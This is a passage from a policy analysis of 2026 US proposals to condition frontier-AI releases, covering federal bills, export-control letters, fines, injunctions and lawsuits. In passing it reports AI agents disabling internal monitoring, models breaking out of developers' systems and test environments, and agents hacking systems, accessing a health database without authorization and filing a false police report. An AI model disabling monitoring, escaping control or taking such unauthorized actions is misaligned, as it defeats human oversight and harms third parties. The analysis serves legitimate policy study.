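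On this description, release is allowed by default. A duty of care requires the developer to act carefully but does not require it to wait for anyone. The developer of the $300 million model might breach the duty by launching mid-evaluation, since a careful company would probably finish first, but stopping the launch would take a lawsuit or a blocking decision. Nobody outside the talks can say what evidence the government would need, how quickly it would have to decide, or whether the model would stay off the market during the court case.

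Cruz wrote that the work concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A final text limited to those risks would cover the invented model but not a model that broke out of its developer's systems, the kind of incident that had alarmed Congress over the summer.

### Who should run the tests

According to Stan, the senators disagreed mainly about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

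The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many others, including Consumer Reports, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, sent Senate leaders a letter on 16 September listing their minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies"; mandatory independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment; and a federal law that states could go beyond. Citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers, they argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

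The July FRONTIER Act only partly meets these demands. Congress would set the standard, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. But each verification organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, so two organizations could lawfully test similar models in different ways and reach opposite conclusions.

Private testers also have critics. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on outside assessors the companies have chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

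The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this. A verification organization would have to show its independence from the industry. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. The threat to its licence matters because the bill makes these organizations immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct. The bill is weaker on payment. It forbids developers to tie the fee for the separate annual compliance audit to the result, but it leaves verification organizations' conflicts of interest to later regulation. The ban should also cover verification fees.

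*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that several outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Federal licensing would give evaluators some protection against charges of bias, but it would also let a hostile administration decide who counts as independent.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relies on severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and a test that models would have to pass before the government could buy them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the necessary methods do not yet exist, so the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence". This is a serious problem for any release condition, and worst for one that bars release by default. A missing method would then hold up every model, whereas under a blocking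 power it would hold up only the government's case for blocking one.

A policy paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes to start with the methods. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government does for dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks. Six months seems optimistic for a science that its own practitioners call immature, but the order of the steps is right, and the examiners would know about a risk before a model's release.

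### October and November: Anthropic's proposals

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft provides for outside evaluation and would let the government block a model, but only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The evaluators would not need a licence. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports a harm threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

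Both bills allow release by default, but they differ on whether a launch can proceed during a dispute. Under section 8, the Secretary's order stops the launch immediately and the developer has to seek relief, while Anthropic's draft lets the launch proceed unless a judge stops it. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but even a one-day delay may be too long if the model's weights are published.

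Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and on the two points above they were right. Anthropic could reply that a judge is a better safeguard against a political or mistaken order than a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary. The company had itself just been subject to an order issued without a hearing. A compromise would let the Secretary act first but require a judge's approval within a few days.

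The $300 million model would almost certainly launch under Anthropic's draft, because the government would have to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent while the best evidence was only half complete.

The trigger is close to one that Anthropic proposed to California legislators in 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

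Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. This would temporarily bar one kind of internal use without any finding that the model was dangerous. It would not by itself delay sales to customers, so the developer of the $300 million model could sell access through its app while its researchers waited to use the model on the next one. How the outline would treat the unfinished evaluation depends on whether it requires developers to complete outside testing before release or only to arrange it.

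David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford resident evaluators more easily than new rivals can, and a company that helps write the rules will tend to prefer ones it already meets.

But it is hard to see how making Anthropic wait before using its best model for research would favor it over a competitor that is behind. Tiers can also protect newcomers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up below the spending thresholds has few duties beyond reporting. The charge of capture fits the October draft better, though for the opposite reason, since safety advocates complained that a developer had proposed rules too lenient toward developers.

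### 19 November: corrective orders and emergency authority

On 19 November, Trahan released revised FRONTIER provisions that add corrective orders, which let officials require a developer to change inadequate safeguards. These orders deal with the problem Bullock identified in June.

This gives officials an option between publishing a bad report and shutting a model down. They could order the developer of the $300 million model to finish the evaluation and close any gaps the experts found, without restricting the rest of its business. Release would still be allowed by default, so officials would have to issue the order before the launch to prevent it.

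On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and provide "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Republican, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". Jacobs, a Democrat, objected that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

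"Serious and immediate danger" sounds narrower than the FRONTIER Act's trigger, because it describes the danger itself, not just the risk, as immediate. The emergency authority matters less here, however, because the proposal also makes release depend on risk, under federal safety standards with government testing. A developer could not lawfully release a model that failed the standards, even if no official had issued an order.

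Whether the SAFE AI Act bars release by default depends on wording its sponsors did not publish with the outline. If a developer must wait for the government's test results, a slow laboratory could hold up a harmless model, and the drafters would need to set a deadline. If the developer only has to hand over the model for testing, it could release the model the next day. The $300 million model is probably barred under the first reading. Under the second, that depends on whether its half-tested safeguards satisfy the federal standards. The outline promises due process but leaves the time limits, the burden of proof and the route of appeal to the bill text.

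The MONITOR Act, introduced two weeks later, bars release by default because it requires approval first. The developer of the $300 million model would have to wait for approval regardless of its test results.

| Proposal | If nobody acts | Launch of the $300 million model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Allowed | Goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Allowed | Goes ahead unless the Secretary issues an order |
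| Lieu's shutdown bill, July | Allowed | Goes ahead; officials could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Allowed | Goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Allowed | Goes ahead unless a court finds imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's outline, November | Allowed, except for a fixed wait before some internal use | Unclear, depending on when outside testing must end |
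| Revised FRONTIER provisions, November | Allowed | Goes ahead unless officials order a correction or a halt |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Barred for models that fail federal standards | Probably barred if test results must come first |
| MONITOR Act, December | Barred | Waits for approval |

### What the next Congress will inherit

Only some of these proposals exist as legislative text that can be analyzed line by line. The June draft and H.R. 9925 are public in full. The Senate draft had no published text when its terms leaked in September, and the senators have introduced nothing since. Anthropic's bill is public only because of a leak, and the company has said it will rewrite part of the text. The Amodei essay and the SAFE AI Act outline describe what the law should do but lack the definitions a court would need to decide a case.

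H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act will almost certainly lapse with the current Congress. The outlines have not been formally introduced, so they cannot lapse. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees responsible, so they could introduce it in the new Congress. The Senate negotiators could also introduce their own bill then if they agree on who runs the tests.

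## Testing before release without a statute: voluntary review and export controls

Congress has enacted none of these bills, so federal officials have relied on voluntary agreements, under which developers let them test models, and on existing export controls. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's use of those controls took Anthropic's newest public model off the market for nearly three weeks.

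### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what someone who defeated the safeguards could get out of the model, but it does not measure the risk that remains with the safeguards on, which is what a risk condition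 depends on.

Experts from several agencies share feedback on the tests through a task force that CAISI convenes, and some testing can be classified. The developer may use the findings to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". The announcement mentions no duty to publish the results, wait for them before release or fix what the testers find. The developer of the $300 million model could start selling access the same day it gives CAISI a copy.

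CAISI's position is also insecure because it has no statutory basis. In June, the White House issued a directive that curbed the unit, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May. The signing was called off a few hours beforehand, after Trump discussed the text with David Sacks and some people in industry, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The original draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the version Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

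Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models.

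The government's access lasts up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organizations that get a model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. Press reports often count the 30 days back from public release instead. If a developer gives a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the order's wording would let the government's access begin on 2 August, while the press version would start it on 1 September, the same day the partners get the model.

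Thirty days is also a maximum. The order does not require a developer to delay a launch if officials have not finished or have found something alarming.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This restricts only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue the government for breaking 3(c). According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the president could not have created a licensing system by order anyway unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

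The cyber benchmark does not measure other dangers. If the $300 million model could help novices make a biological weapon but was only mediocre at hacking, the order would give the NSA no basis for designating it.

The framework that officials finished in August may be broader. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and no single office would be in charge.

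### The June export-control letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group working on cyber defense. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received the government's approval to deploy it.

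Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tested the finding and concluded that weaker models already on the market could do the same things. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the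 decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Without the details of that evaluation, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

#### The legal authority

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it notify one company confidentially that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce claimed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get the item.

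The second ground fits the letter poorly because the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while Commerce restricted people from every foreign country.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce might reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, but according to the essay, the department's rules do not treat merely potential access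 to technology as a release.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published on 15 June, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority plausible and the facts unclear, though some other lawyers thought the claim weak. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. The letter's text made the worldwide ban harder to defend, because the military-intelligence rule it cited is much narrower than the ban.

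No court settled the question, so Commerce could make the same claim again. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

#### How the episode ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refused more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

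Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, and the company complied without needing a letter.

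### How well these tools replace a clause in law

The export-control letter took effect at once, and Kessler said that such letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licence applications. But a statute can be just as fast, since an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also bind a developer immediately. The letter came after launch, when customers had already begun to rely on the model, so a clause that applied before release would have caused them much less trouble.

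Export controls also don't cover some of the people a release condition is meant to stop. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept selling Fable 5 to any American, including one planning an attack. The letter led to the model's removal from the whole market only because Anthropic had no nationality check.

Voluntary review and export controls are weakest against the publication of weights. The August framework does not cover open models. Export rules have an exception for widely disseminated software, which a developer could try to invoke once its weights were public. By then, a licence requirement would not recover the copies already downloaded. Foreign developers are harder still to regulate with either tool. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), a lobbyist says the framework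 was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced open models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

#### Secrecy

Some secrecy is sensible, since a public cyber benchmark would show developers what to train for and attackers what to look for. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules of the review secret. The White House showed the August framework only to companies it invited and had still not published it as of 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). People in industry told Semafor that firms that were not briefed may decide against joining because they know too little about the framework (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). A drafter could keep the test questions classified and still publish who is covered, how long a review lasts and what happens to a model that does badly.

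#### Due process

Anthropic got no hearing before the June letter and had to negotiate its return to the market without a written explanation of the problem. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement.

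A statute might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The controls lasted 18 days, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. But the bill's hearing and written findings would have let Anthropic answer the evidence directly and given later developers a decision to learn from.

#### Whether a developer can decline

Any developer can formally refuse a review, but refusing is risky. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model's spread if they skip the voluntary review, according to S&P Global. In June, the White House was also publicly pressing Meta to join, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). A company could refuse and challenge any letter in court, perhaps successfully, but its product might be off the market during the case.

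Voluntary review doesn't protect a developer either, because it has no legal effect and another part of the same department can still act against the developer. If Dawn's source is right, Anthropic submitted its model, got approval and lost the market three days after launch.

### Whether Congress needs to act

Critics of the June letter mostly object to the government inventing the procedure as it goes, not to its having the power to stop a dangerous release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted after launch and without agreed thresholds. The article added that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued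 that the June order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the limits on both Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

Anthropic concluded that Congress should legislate. In its June statement, it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in taking that position that week, but two years earlier in California it had also proposed enforcement against imminent catastrophic risks.

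The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argued in May that voluntary review is enough. It said developers could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, giving officials time to identify threats and coordinate a response. This would need no new law. The institute also warned that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

The record partly supports this view. The leading American developers signed agreements, and CAISI ran dozens of evaluations without a statute or a queue for permits. But the June letter, which came after the institute wrote, weakened its second argument. Officials found a means of control in existing export law, so the absence of a new statute did not protect companies from arbitrary action. Voluntary review also did not give the government enough confidence to leave Fable 5 on sale.

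The institute could still object that a new statute would simply give officials a second power to block models, which is a fair objection if the bill leaves their existing powers unchanged. A drafter can meet much of it by making the new procedure the only way to restrict a model on safety grounds, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do for imminent catastrophic risk. It would also help to bar officials from halting a model they have already reviewed unless they show the developer new evidence.

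## Setting penalties and injunctions

A release condition needs a remedy for developers that ignore it, but most remedies are available only after the developer has broken the law or the model has hurt someone.

### What each remedy can do

| Remedy | Effect | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | The company pays a sum to the state | After a breach, which for a release ban means after launch |
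| Daily fine | The company pays for each day the breach lasts | The first day of the breach |
| Injunction | A court orders the company to act or to stop | Before release |
| Shutdown or deletion order | The company turns the model off or destroys its weights | Before release, once the model exists |
| Damages | The company compensates people for their losses | After harm |
| Officer's liability for false certification | The state punishes the person who signed | Once the officer has filed the statement |

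A fine may persuade a developer to wait, but only an order barring release can stop one that is willing to pay.

A company can reverse a shutdown but not a deletion. If a court ordered the developer of the invented $300 million model to delete it, and an appeal court later disagreed, the company would have to train the model again. Deletion also destroys evidence, because investigators can no longer test the model. A drafter who wants courts to have the power to order deletion should let the court keep the weights in secure storage until the appeals are over. A shutdown can also do damage if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. Neither order affects copies that other people have already downloaded.

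Under early versions of SB 1047, an officer who knowingly signed a false certificate would have risked up to four years in prison for perjury. The final text dropped the perjury penalty but still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the annual statement of compliance. Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, except those made in good faith.

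Personal liability works best when the officer certifies a fact, such as "Outside experts finished their evaluation on 3 May," rather than a claim that is partly a prediction, such as "the model is safe." The $300 million model's evaluation is half finished on launch day, so an officer asked to certify that it was complete would know the statement was false. The certification affects the release only if it must be filed before launch.

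### How SB 1047's remedies changed

Under the March 2024 text, the attorney general could seek an injunction or other order against a developer, including an order to delete the model and its weights. A court could also order a full shutdown and award damages to people harmed by the violation. These remedies were available only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The committee listed the civil penalty separately, without that limit.

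The California Legislature's final version nearly reversed this arrangement. Section 22606 applied the harm condition to the fine but not to injunctions, which it listed in a separate paragraph.

| Point | March 2024 | As enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30% | 10%, then 30% |
| Percentage of what | Cost of developing the model, excluding labor | Market price of the compute used to train it |
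| Fine requires harm or imminent risk | Not in the committee's summary | Yes |
| Injunction requires harm or imminent risk | Yes | Not stated |
| Deletion and shutdown orders | Named | Not named |
| Damages | For people harmed | "Monetary damages", plus punitive damages |

The final arrangement suits a release condition better, because the state could have asked a court to stop a dangerous launch before anyone was hurt. It also partly answered Anthropic's objection to penalties before harm. The court could still grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, so the attorney general might have asked for deletion. The developer would have replied that legislators had considered that remedy and removed it.

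The change of base could have lowered the fine. If the developer of the $300 million model had spent another $100 million on data and failed experiments, the maximum first fine could have been $40 million under the March text. Under the enrolled text it would have been $30 million, because only the cost of training compute counted.

A fine would have required much less harm than the "critical harm" in the release ban. Any death, bodily harm, property damage or theft caused by the violation would have been enough. A developer that skipped its safety assessment and released a model that wiped one customer's files could therefore have faced the $30 million maximum, although a court could have set a much lower fine.

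The enrolled section has two drafting faults:

- It let the attorney general recover damages without specifying whether the money would go to the victims. The March version had been clearer.
- It fined auditors for breaking paragraph (6) of the audit rules, but that paragraph told the *developer* to publish the audit report. The ban on auditors' misrepresentations was in paragraph (7). The mistake would have done little damage, since a separate clause covered auditors who broke the other rules intentionally or recklessly.

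Two other provisions are worth copying. One would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. The other would have required courts to disregard a corporate structure that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability, so a developer could not have escaped a fine by putting its model in a subsidiary with no assets.

### What the $300 million model's developer would pay

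The table assumes the developer's revenue is above $500 million, so that the main duties in the three state laws apply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the fines in those laws.

| Law or bill | Fine | For this model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as enrolled | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Up to $30 million, then $90 million |
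| RAISE Act, as passed | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | The same |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| SB 53 (California) | Up to $1 million per violation | The same |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | At least $1 million a day | At least $90 million after 90 days |

Of these fines, only SB 1047's rises with the cost of the model. The maximum fine for a first violation under New York's amended act is about 0.3% of what this developer spent on compute. Illinois sets its fine according to the severity of the violation.

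S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would instead set a minimum fine for each day that a developer failed to participate in the federal evaluation programme or deployed a model without complying. A company that refused to hand over its training data for 30 days would owe as much as SB 1047's maximum first fine, even if its model was harmless.

A minimum daily fine puts heavy pressure on a developer to comply, even if it has an honest legal objection. The company might believe that the Energy Department didn't need its training data, but going to court over it could cost $1 million a day. A drafter could suspend the fine during a good-faith challenge if the developer keeps the model off the market until the court decides.

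The 2026 federal bills rely less on fines than on orders, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency suspensions and the corrective orders added in November.

### Whether a fine could outweigh an early launch

Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is roughly $137 million a day. The table compares the fines with the revenue of a company that size and a company just above the $500 million threshold.

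| Fine | At $50 billion a year | At $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 11 minutes of revenue | 18 hours |
| $30 million | 5 hours | 22 days |
| $90 million | 16 hours | 66 days |

A developer deciding whether to wait will care less about its total revenue than about the profit it would lose by waiting. Suppose the outside experts need three more weeks to finish testing the $300 million model. Some customers will buy three weeks later, so the developer loses little on them, but others will sign with a rival and never come back. If waiting costs the developer $2 million in profit a day, launching three weeks early is worth $42 million.

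No fine for a first violation in the table of laws and bills comes to that much. Even if the developer were sure to pay a $30 million fine, it would still come out $12 million ahead. With the $90 million fine for a repeat violation, waiting would be the better choice only if the developer thought it had at least a 47% chance of paying in full. The minimum fine under S. 2938 would total $21 million over the three weeks, half of the developer's $42 million gain.

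SB 1047's harm condition would have weakened the deterrent further, because the fine would mainly have punished developers whose violations led to harm or an imminent threat. If the developer put the chance of either at 1%, the expected fine would have been at most $300,000.

Fines have more effect on a company that gains little from launching early. If each day of waiting cost a company $100,000, launching 21 days early would be worth $2.1 million. The $10 million fine in the RAISE Act as passed would outweigh that gain if the chance of having to pay it were above 21%. The $1 million maximum for a first violation under current state laws would be less than the gain even if the company were certain to pay it.

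A public finding that a company broke its safety promises may hurt it more than the fine, since business customers and investors will notice. But that effect is hard to predict, and a drafter can't set its size.

Taking away the developer's gain is more reliable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in his suit over OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. A release condition could include a similar rule, such as this invented one: "A developer that deploys a model in violation of this section shall pay all revenue from that model during the violation, and $1 million for each day it continues."

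Under such a clause, the developer of the $300 million model would earn nothing from the three weeks, whatever the company's size. Revenue from the new model could be hard to separate if the company sold it in the same subscription as older ones, so the statute should specify how to divide the revenue. The daily sum matters most for a developer that publishes its weights, because it may earn nothing from them directly.

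Damages could be larger than any of these sums, but they come only after the harm.

### What an attorney general would have to prove

Under SB 1047's final text, the attorney general could have stopped the $300 million launch only after showing that the developer had breached either the ban on release or its own safety protocol. A breach of the protocol would have been easier to show if the protocol required outside experts to finish their work before launch.

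An injunction would have required a breach that threatened irreparable injury. Mass deaths from a biological weapon would plainly be irreparable, so the two sides would have argued about how likely those deaths were.

A full trial would take far longer than the three weeks at stake, so the attorney general would have asked for a preliminary injunction, which holds until trial, and perhaps for a temporary restraining order to cover the days before the hearing. When ruling on such requests, California judges consider how likely the applicant is to win at trial and which side would suffer more in the meantime.

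Public authorities have an advantage at this stage. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government body is enforcing a law that expressly provides for injunctions and will probably win at trial, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge compares the actual harms. A three-week delay would rarely do grave harm to a company with $50 billion in revenue, though it might to a start-up about to run out of money.

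A drafter should therefore authorize injunctions in the statute itself, as SB 1047 did. SB 53 does not, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that releasing a model in breach of a framework is an unlawful business practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, which provides for injunctions. One sentence in SB 53 would have made that argument unnecessary: "The attorney general may obtain an injunction against a deployment that would violate this chapter, without proof of actual damage."

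The attorney general also needs evidence before a model is released. Under SB 1047, the developer's first statement about its assessment could have come after release, and a subpoena may not produce the records quickly. In the OpenAI suit, the California Attorney General's office alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information.

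A release clause could require a developer to hand over test records within five days of a request and bar the launch until it does. The attorney general would then need to prove only that the developer had not handed them over.

On these facts, the attorney general would probably win a short injunction if the developer had promised a finished evaluation in its protocol, and would probably lose otherwise. An injunction would be more likely if the developer planned to publish the weights, since no later judgment could undo the release.

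### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two suits filed within four days in San Francisco Superior Court ask judges to restrain frontier developers under general statutes. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the first and broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

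The nonprofits are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include AI systems improving themselves and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when that article appeared on 13 November.

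The choice of statute matters because private groups have little role under the frontier-AI laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their laws. SB 53 has no express bar, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it. Employees can sue under its whistleblower provisions if their employer retaliates against them.

A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. This may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna.

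Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's amended filing for its share sale, which warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That admission helps anyone seeking an injunction because it suggests that money could not repair the harm.

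The complaint also describes actual incidents, including an attempt to hack a University of New Mexico library, unauthorized access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are stronger evidence of a breach than executives' predictions, but they support a narrower order than the one the nonprofits want. If the unlawful practice is letting poorly monitored agents reach the internet, a judge can forbid that without stopping all development.

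SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. This weakens any argument by the companies that California has already decided how to regulate frontier models, and that the act lets them release a model if they publish the required documents and follow their frameworks. The breadth of the order is a bigger problem for the nonprofits, because the judge would have to define a "new" model and decide whether the order covered a minor update or a security fix. The nonprofits would also lack the presumption in *IT Corp.*, which helps only public authorities.

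Bonta's suit of 16 November has a better chance of producing an order. It concerns one company and one set of practices. Bonta seeks civil penalties and changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises misled the public, which he can try to prove by comparing the promises with the company's records. Under his public nuisance claim, he seeks abatement, an order to remove the danger.

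OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Those steps could persuade a judge that an injunction is no longer necessary, unless Bonta can show that the danger continues. As evidence that it does, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. The argument that OpenAI is being singled out would help it much less in the nonprofits' case, where four of its main rivals are also defendants.

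Florida's attorney general has gone further than Bonta and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would work much like a release condition for one company, but would take effect during development. The judge would have to decide who counts as a third party, what the guardrails must achieve and when they are good enough, because no statute defines these terms.

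## Keeping state conditions in force under federal preemption

The California and Florida suits rest on state law, which Congress can displace. Since May 2025 the Trump administration and members of both parties have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. None of these attempts had become law by 5 December 2026.

### The moratorium and the defense bill, 2025

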